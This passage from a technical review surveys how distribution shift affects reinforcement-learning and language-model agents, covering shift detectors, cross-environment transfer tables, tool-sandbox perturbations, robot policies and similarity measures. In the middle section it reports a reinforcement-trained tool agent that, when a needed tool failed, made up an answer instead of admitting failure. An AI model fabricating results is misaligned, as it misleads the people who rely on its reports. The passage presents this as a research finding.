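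The second study by Mittag and colleagues adjusts the strength of each fault by its effect on the data, such as the distance between the altered and normal states, so the strongest version of a fault isn't necessarily the most harmful. Prashant and colleagues draw altered physical settings at random from wide ranges. Gravity in LunarLander is −10 in training and anywhere from −0.1 to −12 in the altered runs. A run at −9.9 would count as shifted even if the agent landed just as well, and a detector that did not flag it would score lower.

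Nasvytis and colleagues come closest to including reward. They choose three noise levels that lower the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%, even after it has trained with that noise. In Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm, DEXTER's AUROC for detecting a shift to correlated noise, where each value depends on the previous one, rose from 0.74 at the lightest level to 0.99 at the strongest. But the percentages measure the reward lost to independent noise, which was present before the shift. The results don't include the effect of the shift itself on reward. The AUROC may have risen only because stronger noise makes the correlation easier to detect.

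A direct test would introduce each fault while the agent is running and compare the agent's total reward with that of a normal run from the same starting conditions. Researchers could then check whether runs with higher detector scores lose more reward, and how often an alarm comes before the loss. Mittag and colleagues already have most of what they need to do this for the four live faults in LunarLander, since their software records the reward at every step and makes a matching normal run for each faulty one.

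### Applying the detectors to language-model agents

The experiments by Mittag et al., Nasvytis et al. and Prashant et al. all took place in simulators and included no language-model agents or physical robots. Their AUROCs therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent that shops or writes software, and the methods would need substantial changes to work on one.

Short tasks are one obstacle for these detectors, because a task can end before the detector raises an alarm. DEXTER needs a window of ten steps, and ACTI took an average of 11 steps to raise an alarm after a fault began. In WebShop, an agent trained with reinforcement learning visited an average of only 4.8 pages per attempt, so it would usually have bought something before DEXTER filled its first window. These delays matter less for a coding agent that takes a hundred steps.

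The detectors also need normal behaviour to be predictable. A lander repeats the same task from slightly different starting positions, so its normal speed at step 50 is fairly predictable. A shopping agent receives a new request each time, and its fifth page could be a list of results in one run and a purchase page in another. Comparing scores at the same step number helped ACTI, but it would make less sense for the shopping agent. A developer could instead compare pages of the same type, but would need enough normal examples of each type.

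A dynamics model for a web agent would have to predict the next page from the current page and the click. A detector could score each new page by how improbable its text is under a language model. But unfamiliar products would make a page improbable even if every button worked as before, and the detector might miss a tool that silently returned the wrong number, because the resulting page could still be highly probable. Seegmiller and Preum found that a similar measure for user messages barely changed under real shifts. A developer would have to test such a detector on runs with known outcomes before treating its alarms as predictions of failure.

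## Training on some tasks and testing on others: controlled experiments

Researchers can directly measure how much a shift lowers an agent's performance by training the agent on one set of tasks and testing it on another that differs in a known way. This kind of controlled experiment became common in reinforcement learning with CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates as many levels as researchers want. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents trained on a few hundred levels played those levels almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Some of the gap remained even after training on 16,000 levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) got similar results with Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In some games, agents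 needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Other researchers later used CoinRun to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal. All these agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch. Language models start with broad knowledge, so researchers had to repeat the experiments with them.

### Five environments, one at a time

Xi and colleagues trained language models in one environment and tested them in five. They used the three-billion-parameter (3B) and seven-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024. They trained the models with GRPO, using eight attempts at each task. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions using a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items from the game Minecraft).

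The environments differ in their actions and in how they respond to mistakes. WebShop has two kinds of action and ALFWorld has thirteen. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, while ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

The table shows transfer in points, calculated from the published scores, for each pair of training and test environments. Results for the 3B model come first, followed by those for the 7B model. Where the training and test environments are the same, the figure is the held-in gain.

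| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
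| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

The 3B model gained an average of about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the other environments. The 7B model gained about 41 and 3.4 points. The individual scores in the table are better evidence than the overall averages beside them, because Xi and colleagues miscalculated one of those averages. They report an overall gain of 4.56 points for the 3B model trained in SearchQA, but the scores in that row give a gain of 7.37.

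Twelve of the 40 held-out cells are negative. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. TextCraft has only 100 test tasks, so the standard error of a score near 35% can be as high as 4.8 points, however often the agent attempts each task. A fall of 18 points is too large to explain by sampling error.

In six of the 20 pairs of different environments, one model improved and the other got worse. Both models had the same tasks, so no measure based only on the tasks could have predicted both results. Transfer also depended on direction. Training the 7B model in SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18.5 points, but training it in WebShop raised its SearchQA score by only 2.1. This is partly because SearchQA scores are hard to raise; even training in SearchQA added only 14.9 points. But as a share of the gain from direct training, transfer was still 32% from SearchQA to WebShop and 14% from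 WebShop to SearchQA. MMD and Wasserstein distance are the same in both directions, so neither could explain this difference.

Xi and colleagues attribute the gain in WebShop to a skill that WebShop and SearchQA both require. In their example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box and gets irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searches for the key details and finds the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld lacked this skill when tested in SearchQA, and in another example it repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

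### Why BabyAI training hurt in WebShop

The largest loss was in WebShop, where the 7B model fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's list of valid actions. They say the agent comes to depend on the list during training and gets worse at reasoning over many steps, so it fails to produce valid actions in environments that don't provide one.

The rest of the table fits this explanation poorly. The 3B model had the same training, including the list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list valid actions either, yet the 7B model did slightly better in both after training in BabyAI. Dependence on the list may still be part of the cause, and researchers could test this by hiding the list during training.

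The loss doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. Xi and colleagues also trained 7B models in one environment and then in a second. After further training in BabyAI, the WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.00 for a model first trained in TextCraft, and from 34.31 to 25.68 for one first trained in ALFWorld. A model first trained in WebShop kept its score there, at about 86.

### Two environments in a row

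These two-stage runs also give some evidence on whether training in more environments helps in new ones. Xi and colleagues ran all 20 ordered pairs, leaving three unseen environments per pair and 60 held-out scores in total. On average, these scores are 3.8 points higher than the untrained model's, only slightly more than the 3.4-point gain from training in one environment.

Training in two environments in sequence can lower a score that training in either one alone raises. Training only in ALFWorld raised the 7B model's BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training only in WebShop raised it to 79.2, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order can matter too. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, but one trained in SearchQA and then BabyAI scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6. The published table doesn't show how much these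 results would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so any one of them could be unusual.

Agents mostly kept what they had learned in the first environment. One that trained in WebShop and then TextCraft fell only from 86.50 to 86.32 in WebShop. It scored 82.50 in TextCraft, compared with 80.88 for an agent trained only in TextCraft. In some cases scores fell further, such as from 80.9 to 71.6 in TextCraft after further training in SearchQA. An operator who adds a new environment to an agent's training therefore has some reason to expect its old skills to survive, but much less basis for predicting its score in a third environment.

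### From easy tasks to hard ones

A shift in difficulty within one environment hurt performance much less. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded, then trained separate models on each group. In WebShop, training only on easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5.

Some improvement on hard tasks could come from selection alone, since a model's worst results tend to improve on a second attempt. This can't explain much of the 60-point gain, because the 3B model wasn't used to sort the tasks and its score on the hard WebShop tasks still rose from 10.6 to 75.3 after the same kind of training.

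After training on easy tasks, the 7B model scored 88.1 on easy WebShop tasks and 77.5 on hard ones, a generalisation gap of 10.6 points. Most of this gap comes from task difficulty rather than the shift. A 7B model trained on hard tasks scored 81.4 on them, so training on easy tasks instead lowered the score by only 3.9 points. The table shows the same comparison for each environment, using the 7B model's scores on hard tasks.

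| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

The shift lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, while training on easy tasks raised them by 11 to 68 points. With the 3B model, training on easy tasks gave better results on the hard tasks of TextCraft and BabyAI than training on hard tasks did. A warning triggered by harder test tasks would have stopped agents that had improved a great deal.

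Training also made the agents quicker. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model used an average of 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8, and 161 tokens of text instead of 625.

### Changing one part of a tool-using agent's world

When an agent moves from shopping tasks to household tasks, many things change at once, so we can't tell from its score which change hurt its performance. Lv and colleagues built a sandbox, a small simulated world in which they could change one thing at a time. It holds a database of places in Beijing with invented names and phone numbers. The agent has 12 tools, each of which answers one kind of question. To find a location from a phone number, for example, it has to look up the name for that number and then the coordinates for that name. Each task takes one to six such steps.

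The researchers trained two copies of the 7B Qwen2.5 model on 6,050 tasks, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning (GRPO), and tested both on 880 tasks about places that were not in the training database. When only the places were new, the model got 29% of the tasks right before training, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% after reinforcement learning. The researchers then altered the requests, the tools or the tools' replies.

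The table shows what share of its normal accuracy each agent kept at the end of training. For changes that affect one tool, the figures are for the tool that calculates adult ticket prices.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Field for a tool's inputs has a new name | 99% | 101% |
| Tools reply in free text instead of structured data | 100% | 99% |
| Requests are vague or colloquial | 95% | 82% |
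| Requests contain irrelevant detail | 91% | 67% |
| Tool has a random name | 81% | 87% |
| Tool keeps its name but has a new purpose | 50% | 70% |
| Tool multiplies prices by 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 84% | 101% |
| Tool returns nothing | 56% | 55% |
| Tool says it is obsolete and names its replacement | 59% | 97% |
| Order of the lookups is reversed | 48% | 48% |
| Places and tools become medical ones | 72% | 96% |

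Changing the format barely hurt either agent, but the supervised agent did badly when a tool's name no longer matched its purpose. In that test, the old tool's description said that it now calculated only service fees, and a tool with a different name calculated ticket prices. The supervised agent called the old tool 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the reinforcement-trained agent and under 2% for the model before training. Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised training taught the agent to go by tools' names instead of reading their descriptions.

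The supervised agent also tended to ignore messages from its tools. When a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of a replacement, the agent often treated the notice as a normal result and carried on with its plan. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each agent abandoned a tool that didn't work, with 1 for an immediate switch and values near 0 for many repeated attempts. In this test, the supervised agent scored 0.19 and the reinforcement-trained agent scored 1.00. A likely reason is that the supervised agent learned only from successful demonstrations, in which no tool failed.

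The reinforcement-trained agent had different weaknesses. Irrelevant detail in the request reduced its accuracy from 91% to 61%, below the supervised agent's 75%. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, it often said that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave 80% of its weight to a correct answer and the rest to the right format. Because every training task had an answer, the agent never gained by admitting that it couldn't do a task. The supervised agent was no better, declining only 0.2% of the impossible tasks, while the model before training had declined 12%.

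The last two rows of the table show a problem with warnings that compare texts. The medical version replaced the requests, the tools and their replies, but each medical tool corresponds to one of the original tools, so the same sequence of steps still works. Reversing the lookups changed only a few tool descriptions and kept the same subject. By most measures of wording, the medical version would be further from the training tasks, but reversing the lookups harmed both agents' performance more. The medical result is also weaker evidence of transfer to a new domain than it first appears, because a real clinic's booking system wouldn't have the same structure as a map.

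Lv and colleagues also say that robustness declines as training continues, but the results in their tables are mixed. Between training steps 200 and 800, the supervised agent's retained accuracy fell with irrelevant detail, but it rose from 32% to 50% with the repurposed price tool and from 60% to 72% in the medical version. A developer therefore can't assume that an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) will be more robust to a shift.

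### Training on disturbances

Lv and colleagues tried to repair the supervised agent by replacing 30% of its training demonstrations with altered ones. In these, tools failed and the demonstrator recovered, tools had different names, or the task was impossible and the demonstrator declined it. After this training, the repurposed tool lowered the agent's accuracy by 4% instead of 50%, and the agent declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks, up from 0.2%.

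The altered demonstrations were generated without information about the exact test variations, but the kinds of disturbance were largely the same in training and testing, including redirected tools and fatal errors. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can prepare an agent for the kinds of change its developer anticipates. Whether it also helps with changes nobody anticipated is still an open question, and the robot experiment described below gives some reason to doubt it.

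### The same network with new addresses

A shift can be harmful even if a person would hardly count it as a change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a simulated company network in which an agent plays the attacker and has 100 steps to reach its goal. They made six versions of the network with the same machines, roles, rules and goal, changing only the numerical addresses of the machines and subnetworks. Agents trained on five versions and were tested on the sixth.

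One reinforcement-learning agent won every game in the five networks it trained on and none in a new one. It received each situation as an embedding from a pretrained language model. Ondřej and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the same situations under four address ranges and found four separate clusters, so the agent received dissimilar inputs for situations that called for the same action.

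Removing the addresses from the agent's input helped in one design but not in another. An agent whose inputs described each machine by its role and services won 65.5% of games in the new network. But two simpler agents, whose inputs also left out addresses, won only 2–3%, below the 6% won by an agent acting at random. These two won 25% and 35% when Ondřej and colleagues trained and tested them on the same network. Either some information about the addresses still reached the agents, perhaps through the order of the available actions, or training on five networks instead of one contributed to the drop.

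Another agent played 150 practice games in the new network before the test, and then won 40% of its test games. An operator warned that the addresses have changed could reasonably let the agent practise first, if a safe copy of the network exists.

The best score, 95%, came from a 120-billion-parameter large language model that followed a written prompt. Ondřej and colleagues never trained it on any of the networks, so the sixth was no newer to it than the other five, and its score isn't evidence that training transfers well. The result does show that a general model can play well without relying on particular addresses. Of the model's 13 losses, 12 came from using up its allowance of invalid actions, so its failures were mostly about the form of its output.

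### Robots and changes during the task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies in simulation and covers the widest range of shifts. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Each policy controls a robot arm using camera images and an instruction. The researchers applied 22 changes before a task, such as a different camera position, and 20 changes during it, such as moving an object while the robot is reaching for it. They tested on eight tasks and checked that the robot could still complete every altered version.

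The policies succeeded on 64% to 98.5% of attempts when nothing changed. Changes made before the start lowered their success rates by an average of 32 percentage points, and changes made during the task lowered them by 26.5 points. High success on the original tasks didn't guarantee a small drop. The policy FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the original tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often when changes were made during the task (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

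The damage depended on the policy as well as on the change. One change to how the robot carries out its actions left 15 of the 17 policies at 5% success or less, while the other two scored 72% and 87%. Timing also mattered, so a test with changes made before the task starts can't replace one with changes made during it, or vice versa. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded on 57% of attempts when the container for an object started in a different position, but on 29% when the container moved during the task. With a change to the camera, it succeeded on 6% of attempts when the change came before the start and 61% when it came during the task.

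Policies may succeed on the original tasks largely by repeating movements learned in training. The researchers found policies that made the usual grasp even when the object was gone, and that moved in almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless text. They caution that these examples don't prove memorisation, but the examples do show how an agent can score well without using information that the task appears to require.

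Training on altered tasks brought no general protection. One version of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT was also trained on altered tasks from an earlier benchmark. Under changes made before the task started, it averaged 59.2%, while the version without this extra training averaged 59.3%. The large improvement that Lv and colleagues achieved by training on disturbances may therefore not extend to other kinds of disturbance.

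All 17 were released policies, many tuned for LIBERO, and the original versions of the eight tasks may have been in their training data. The results therefore measure how well the policies perform familiar tasks when conditions change, and give little information about how well they perform new ones.

### Reinforcement against supervised training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make a strong claim in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass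 points to left and right. RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

Two later studies, mostly on tasks without tools, support only part of the claim. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised training, both on mathematics alone. The reinforcement-trained version did well in other areas, while the supervised version often lost general abilities. But they also compared more than 20 released models, and most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved correspondingly in other areas.

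*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied only reinforcement learning. It compared released models with their earlier versions, and also trained models in one area and tested them in others. Both approaches showed large gains on tasks like those in training, but the gains carried over inconsistently to other areas and could disappear when a new area required a different kind of reasoning.

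These results are compatible because they concern different measures. Reinforcement learning often causes less negative transfer, but its gains can still be narrow, leaving a large generalisation gap. The agents that Xi and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning fit this pattern. Their transfer was positive but small on average, and their gains in the training environment were more than ten times larger. The study had no supervised comparison, so it can't show which method is better, but it shows that reinforcement learning can also cause serious losses, as it did between BabyAI and WebShop.

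The sandbox experiments by Lv and colleagues compare reinforcement learning and supervised training most directly for agents that use tools. Reinforcement learning was much better when a tool's purpose, rule or name changed. The two methods were about equal when a tool returned nothing or the lookups were reversed, and supervised training was better when requests were vague or contained irrelevant detail. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the kind of shift. Chu, Zhai and colleagues had mostly tested rule changes, where that advantage is large.

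Some of the difference may come from the data rather than the training method. During reinforcement learning, an agent makes mistakes and sees what follows, while a supervised agent usually sees only clean successes. When Lv and colleagues added failures and recoveries to the demonstrations, most of supervised training's disadvantage on the repurposed tool disappeared. Researchers would have to give both methods the same range of experiences to separate the two explanations.

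### Small models and simple environments

The language-model agents in these experiments had between three and seven billion parameters and were trained from a 2024 base model. Developers now build agents on much more capable models, which may need less training to cope with an unfamiliar shop or tool. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend with size. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the 3B and 7B models had almost the same average transfer, but often gained and lost on different tasks.

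Most of the agents were also trained in a single environment, whereas a developer who wants a general agent would normally use many. Xi and colleagues did train models on all five environments, either in turn or mixed together, but that left none for a held-out test. Studies that do hold out environments, such as the cross-domain study by Liu and colleagues, support only limited conclusions because they use so few. Five environments give 20 training-test pairs, but the pairs share environments, so they amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests.

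An agent can score low because it has lost a skill or because it uses the wrong output format. In WebShop, an agent that knows which product to buy but writes the command in BabyAI's style gets zero, as does one that has no idea what to buy. A line in the prompt might fix the format, but a lost skill might require more training. Xi and colleagues had another language model sort the failures into eight types. In WebShop, the share that involved contradictions or forgotten steps was 4.3% for agents trained on WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained in other environments. This suggests that format wasn't the only problem, though the model may have mislabeled some failures.

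The environments are simple in ways that matter for warnings. Training runs in the five text environments allowed at most 30 turns, and the sandbox tasks need at most six lookups, so errors have little time to build up. Nothing in these environments resembles a week of work on a large program or a purchase the agent can't undo. The sandbox tools also behave the same way every time, which makes it easy to isolate one change but leaves out the random failures of real services.

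The "unseen" environments may also have been partly familiar to the model. WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI were public years before Qwen2.5, so its pretraining data may have included text about them. Prior knowledge of a held-out environment could raise the model's score there above what it would get in a completely new one.

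## Does measured similarity predict transfer?

Distance-based warnings rely on the assumption that an agent does worse on tasks further from its training tasks. To test this, researchers need to measure both the distance and the agent's transfer for several pairs of training and test sets. The studies that come closest to doing so compare different things, such as the wording of instructions, the properties of an environment or the agent's trajectories, and their results differ.

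### Four environments, one at a time

Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (tasks like ALFWorld's in a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the scores of the last four checkpoints.

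The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained model A with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and model B with supervised learning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with some trajectories from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in percent, with model A's first and model B's second. Model A failed to learn SciWorld, so the SciWorld figures are for model B only.

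| Trained in | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4 / 38.3 | 25.8 / 21.9 | 12.5 / 14.1 | 18.0 |
| WebShop | 58.0 / 67.0 | 10.8 / 17.0 | 12.8 / 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 15.2 / 30.5 | 73.0 / 82.5 | 14.0 / 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Sokoban | 15.0 / 34.0 | 20.5 / 20.0 | 48.5 / 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | – / 35.8 | – / 19.8 | – / 12.0 | 38.2 |

Scores fell in 16 of the 18 cases where the training and test environments differed. The largest drops were in WebShop, where model A went from 34.4% to 15.2% after training in ALFWorld and to 15.0% after training in Sokoban. Negative transfer was much less common in the experiments by Xi and colleagues, possibly in part because of how Liu and colleagues prepared their models. Most of model A's drop in WebShop is forgetting, because its earlier score came from recent training in that environment. By Liu and colleagues'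 own strict definition, WebShop wasn't a held-out environment for either model, and model B's preparation included every environment except Sokoban.

### Rich states and hard plans

Liu and colleagues argue that two properties of the training environment do more to preserve an agent's other skills than realism or textual similarity. The first is the amount of information in each state, which they estimate by the average number of characters per state. The second is planning complexity, which they estimate by the average number of steps model B took over 128 attempts. They limited each attempt to 50 steps and counted every failure as 50.

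To compare training environments, the researchers ranked them by the model's score in each test environment after training, then added up the ranks. A lower total means that training in that environment did less damage elsewhere. The table shows the totals for model B.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
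| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Neither property alone puts the four environments in the right order. The rank correlation with the result, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, is 0.4 for characters and 0.6 for steps. With only four environments, a property unrelated to transfer would reach 0.4 about 38% of the time and 0.6 about 21% of the time. The two properties together fit the results better, but they can be combined in many ways to fit four results. Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

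The step count also reflects how often model B fails, which is a simpler property than planning. If model B succeeded in those 128 attempts about as often as it did in the main tests, failed attempts alone contribute between 31 and 43 steps to each average, and most of the difference between environments comes from how often model B failed. A developer could read the result as advice to train on tasks that the model usually fails, which is useful but doesn't require a theory of planning.

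The claim about text rests largely on one example. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld far more than it resembles Sokoban, yet model B scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Both scores are below the 18.0% it started with, so the example shows that training in Sokoban did less harm, not that it taught the model skills useful in SciWorld. The published table gives no margins of error for this three-point difference.

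The example also does not hold under a fairer comparison. Training in ALFWorld raised model B's ALFWorld score by 60.6 points, while training in Sokoban raised its Sokoban score by only 35.7, and larger gains may come with more forgetting. Liu and colleagues checked this by doubling the length of Sokoban training, which increased the gain to 68.4 points. The SciWorld score then fell to 9.7%, slightly below the score after ALFWorld training. In WebShop, the longer Sokoban training still did less damage than ALFWorld training, with a score of 36.9% compared with 30.5%.

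Other results in the study do support the idea that similar subject matter gives little protection. Model B scored 13.8% in SciWorld after training in WebShop, also higher than after training in ALFWorld. Scores in ALFWorld were almost the same after training in SciWorld (19.8%) and Sokoban (20.0%). If similar text were the main influence, SciWorld training should have led to a clearly higher ALFWorld score.

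### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues then tried to increase the information in each state without changing the task. In half of the training trajectories, they added text irrelevant to the goal. For example, an ALFWorld agent that had to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue. They recommend adding more of this text until the score in the training environment starts to fall.

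The added text improved 11 of 15 scores outside the training environment, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 percentage points. The biggest was in WebShop, where model A, trained in Sokoban, scored 24.8% with the added text and 15.0% without it. Only one of the 15 scores exceeded the starting model's, so the method mostly reduced the losses from training.

Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5% for model A, but their formula gives about 20%, 22% and 30% when applied to the scores in the same table. Their figures for model B, which range from 5.7% to 33.4%, do match the formula.

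They describe this experiment as causal evidence that information-rich states make agents more robust. It is better evidence than the ranking of four environments because they changed the states directly. But the added text was irrelevant, whereas much of the text in a Sokoban state gives the positions of the walls, the box and the target, which the player needs. The agents may have learned to ignore distractions, which is a common reason for adding noise to training data. This may have little to do with how much useful information a state contains.

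One suggested addition, a monitor in an ALFWorld room that shows a random WebShop page, also makes the results harder to interpret. An agent trained with such pages sees WebShop's text before it is tested there, so a better WebShop score could come from familiarity with that text. To rule this out, researchers would have to draw the irrelevant text from a source that none of the test environments use.

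### The same environments with different results

Transfer between the same two environments can differ greatly from one model to another. After training in ALFWorld, model A's WebShop score fell by 19.2 points and model B's by 7.8. The same training raised model A's Sokoban score by 1.5 points and lowered model B's by 4.3. This fits with model B's preparation, which included supervised training on WebShop but not Sokoban.

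Reasoning made an even larger difference. Liu and colleagues normally had the agent write out its reasoning before each action. When they turned this off in both training and testing, model B's WebShop score after ALFWorld training fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. Model A's score in ALFWorld itself rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, so a developer looking only at the training environment might have preferred the version without reasoning. But after WebShop training, model A did better in Sokoban without reasoning, scoring 17.8% instead of 12.8%.

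As with the two model sizes that Xi and colleagues trained, no distance computed from the tasks alone could predict these differences.

### Comparing trajectories

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) compared trajectories to study whether agents trained on short tasks could do longer ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six environments and tested it on versions of the same tasks that were 2 to 64 times longer. In one environment, OOLONG, the agent receives a list of general-knowledge questions and has to work out whether more of them ask for a place or a person. One training list had 787 questions and one test list had 6,374.

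The comparison included several harnesses. Pi, a conventional harness for coding agents, keeps the growing history in the model's prompt and can call helper agents. CodeAct stores the long input outside the prompt and lets the model write programs to read it. The Recursive Language Model (RLM) does the same but also lets those programs send small pieces of the input to new calls of the model.

The main measure was weighted Jaccard similarity. If c_a(t) is the number of times that word or symbol t occurs in trajectory a, then

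J(a, b) = Σ_t min(c_a(t), c_b(t)) / Σ_t max(c_a(t), c_b(t)).

Suppose a training trajectory contains "search" twice, "click" three times and "buy" once, and a test trajectory is the same except that it contains "click" six times. The smaller counts for each word add up to 6 and the larger ones to 9, so the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. The measure ignores order, so an agent that bought first and searched afterwards would get the same score. It also penalises differences in length, so a test trajectory that contained every word four times as often as the training one would score only 0.25.

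For each long test task, the researchers found the three most similar training trajectories and averaged their rewards. This average can serve as a forecast, since it doesn't require knowing whether the agent succeeded on the test task. With RLM and CodeAct, the forecast was close to the actual reward when the trajectories were similar. With Pi, it was often much too high on tasks that require reading and judging text.

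The two harnesses' behavior on OOLONG shows why. In one RLM example, the model wrote nearly the same program in training and testing. The program split the list into batches of 20 questions, sent each batch to a separate call for labelling, and counted the labels. The longer test list needed 321 calls instead of 41, but the model's own trajectory had seven turns instead of eight. The two trajectories had a similarity of 0.60, and both answers were correct. Pi often learned methods that work only on short lists, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand. One pair of Pi trajectories had a similarity of 0.92, the highest of the six pairs published in detail, but only the training answer was correct.

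The six pairs aren't a random sample, and a single OOLONG answer can be right by luck. The broader results still led Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab to warn that similar trajectories are not enough for transfer. They also give a mathematical reason. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between average training reward and average test reward is at most

ε_H + ε_L,

where ε_H limits how much the main model's choice of actions changes, and ε_L limits how much the reward changes when the same actions run on the new tasks. If an agent writes an identical program for both sets of tasks, ε_H is zero, but the program may still fail on the longer input. Trajectory similarity is evidence about ε_H only. To estimate ε_L, a tester needs to know whether the actions worked, much as λ in the bound for classifiers depends on correct answers for the test cases.

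The study also included tests where the subject changed but the method could stay the same. In one, the agent trained on ranking Twitter posts by stance and then ranked chatbot transcripts by the errors they contained. RLM transferred best in all three tests of this kind, although the training and test tasks were worded very differently. In one published pair, the trajectories had a similarity of 0.71, and the reward was 0.91 in training and 0.77 in testing. A warning based on wording would probably have flagged that pair.

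Operators could use trajectory similarity after a trial run in a safe copy of the environment, when nobody has checked the results yet.

### Wording overlap and two kinds of training

The same study's figures allow a rough test of whether wording similarity predicts transfer. The researchers had another language model build synthetic training tasks for eight difficult benchmarks, designed so that the same method would solve them and the real tasks. They scored the overlap in three-word sequences between each real task description and its closest synthetic one on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained one version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the synthetic tasks with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning.

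The table shows this overlap and the gain on each benchmark, calculated from the published scores. The overlap figures come from the supervised training data, so they are only approximate for reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Wording overlap | Gain, supervised | Gain, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBLIQ-Bench | 0.01 | +1.7 | +6.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.02 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| LongReason | 0.02 | +4.8 | +5.4 |
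| CorpusQA | 0.32 | +13.2 | +9.7 |
| LooGLE-v2 | 0.48 | +30.6 | +8.7 |
| ExpertLongBench | 0.75 | +18.1 | +3.3 |
| OOLONG-Real | 0.81 | +9.9 | +16.2 |
| CTC-Bench | 0.99 | +20.7 | +1.7 |

After supervised training, the three benchmarks with almost no overlap had the three smallest gains. The rank correlation between overlap and gain was 0.74, which would arise by chance about 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.02, so overlap did not predict which benchmarks would improve.

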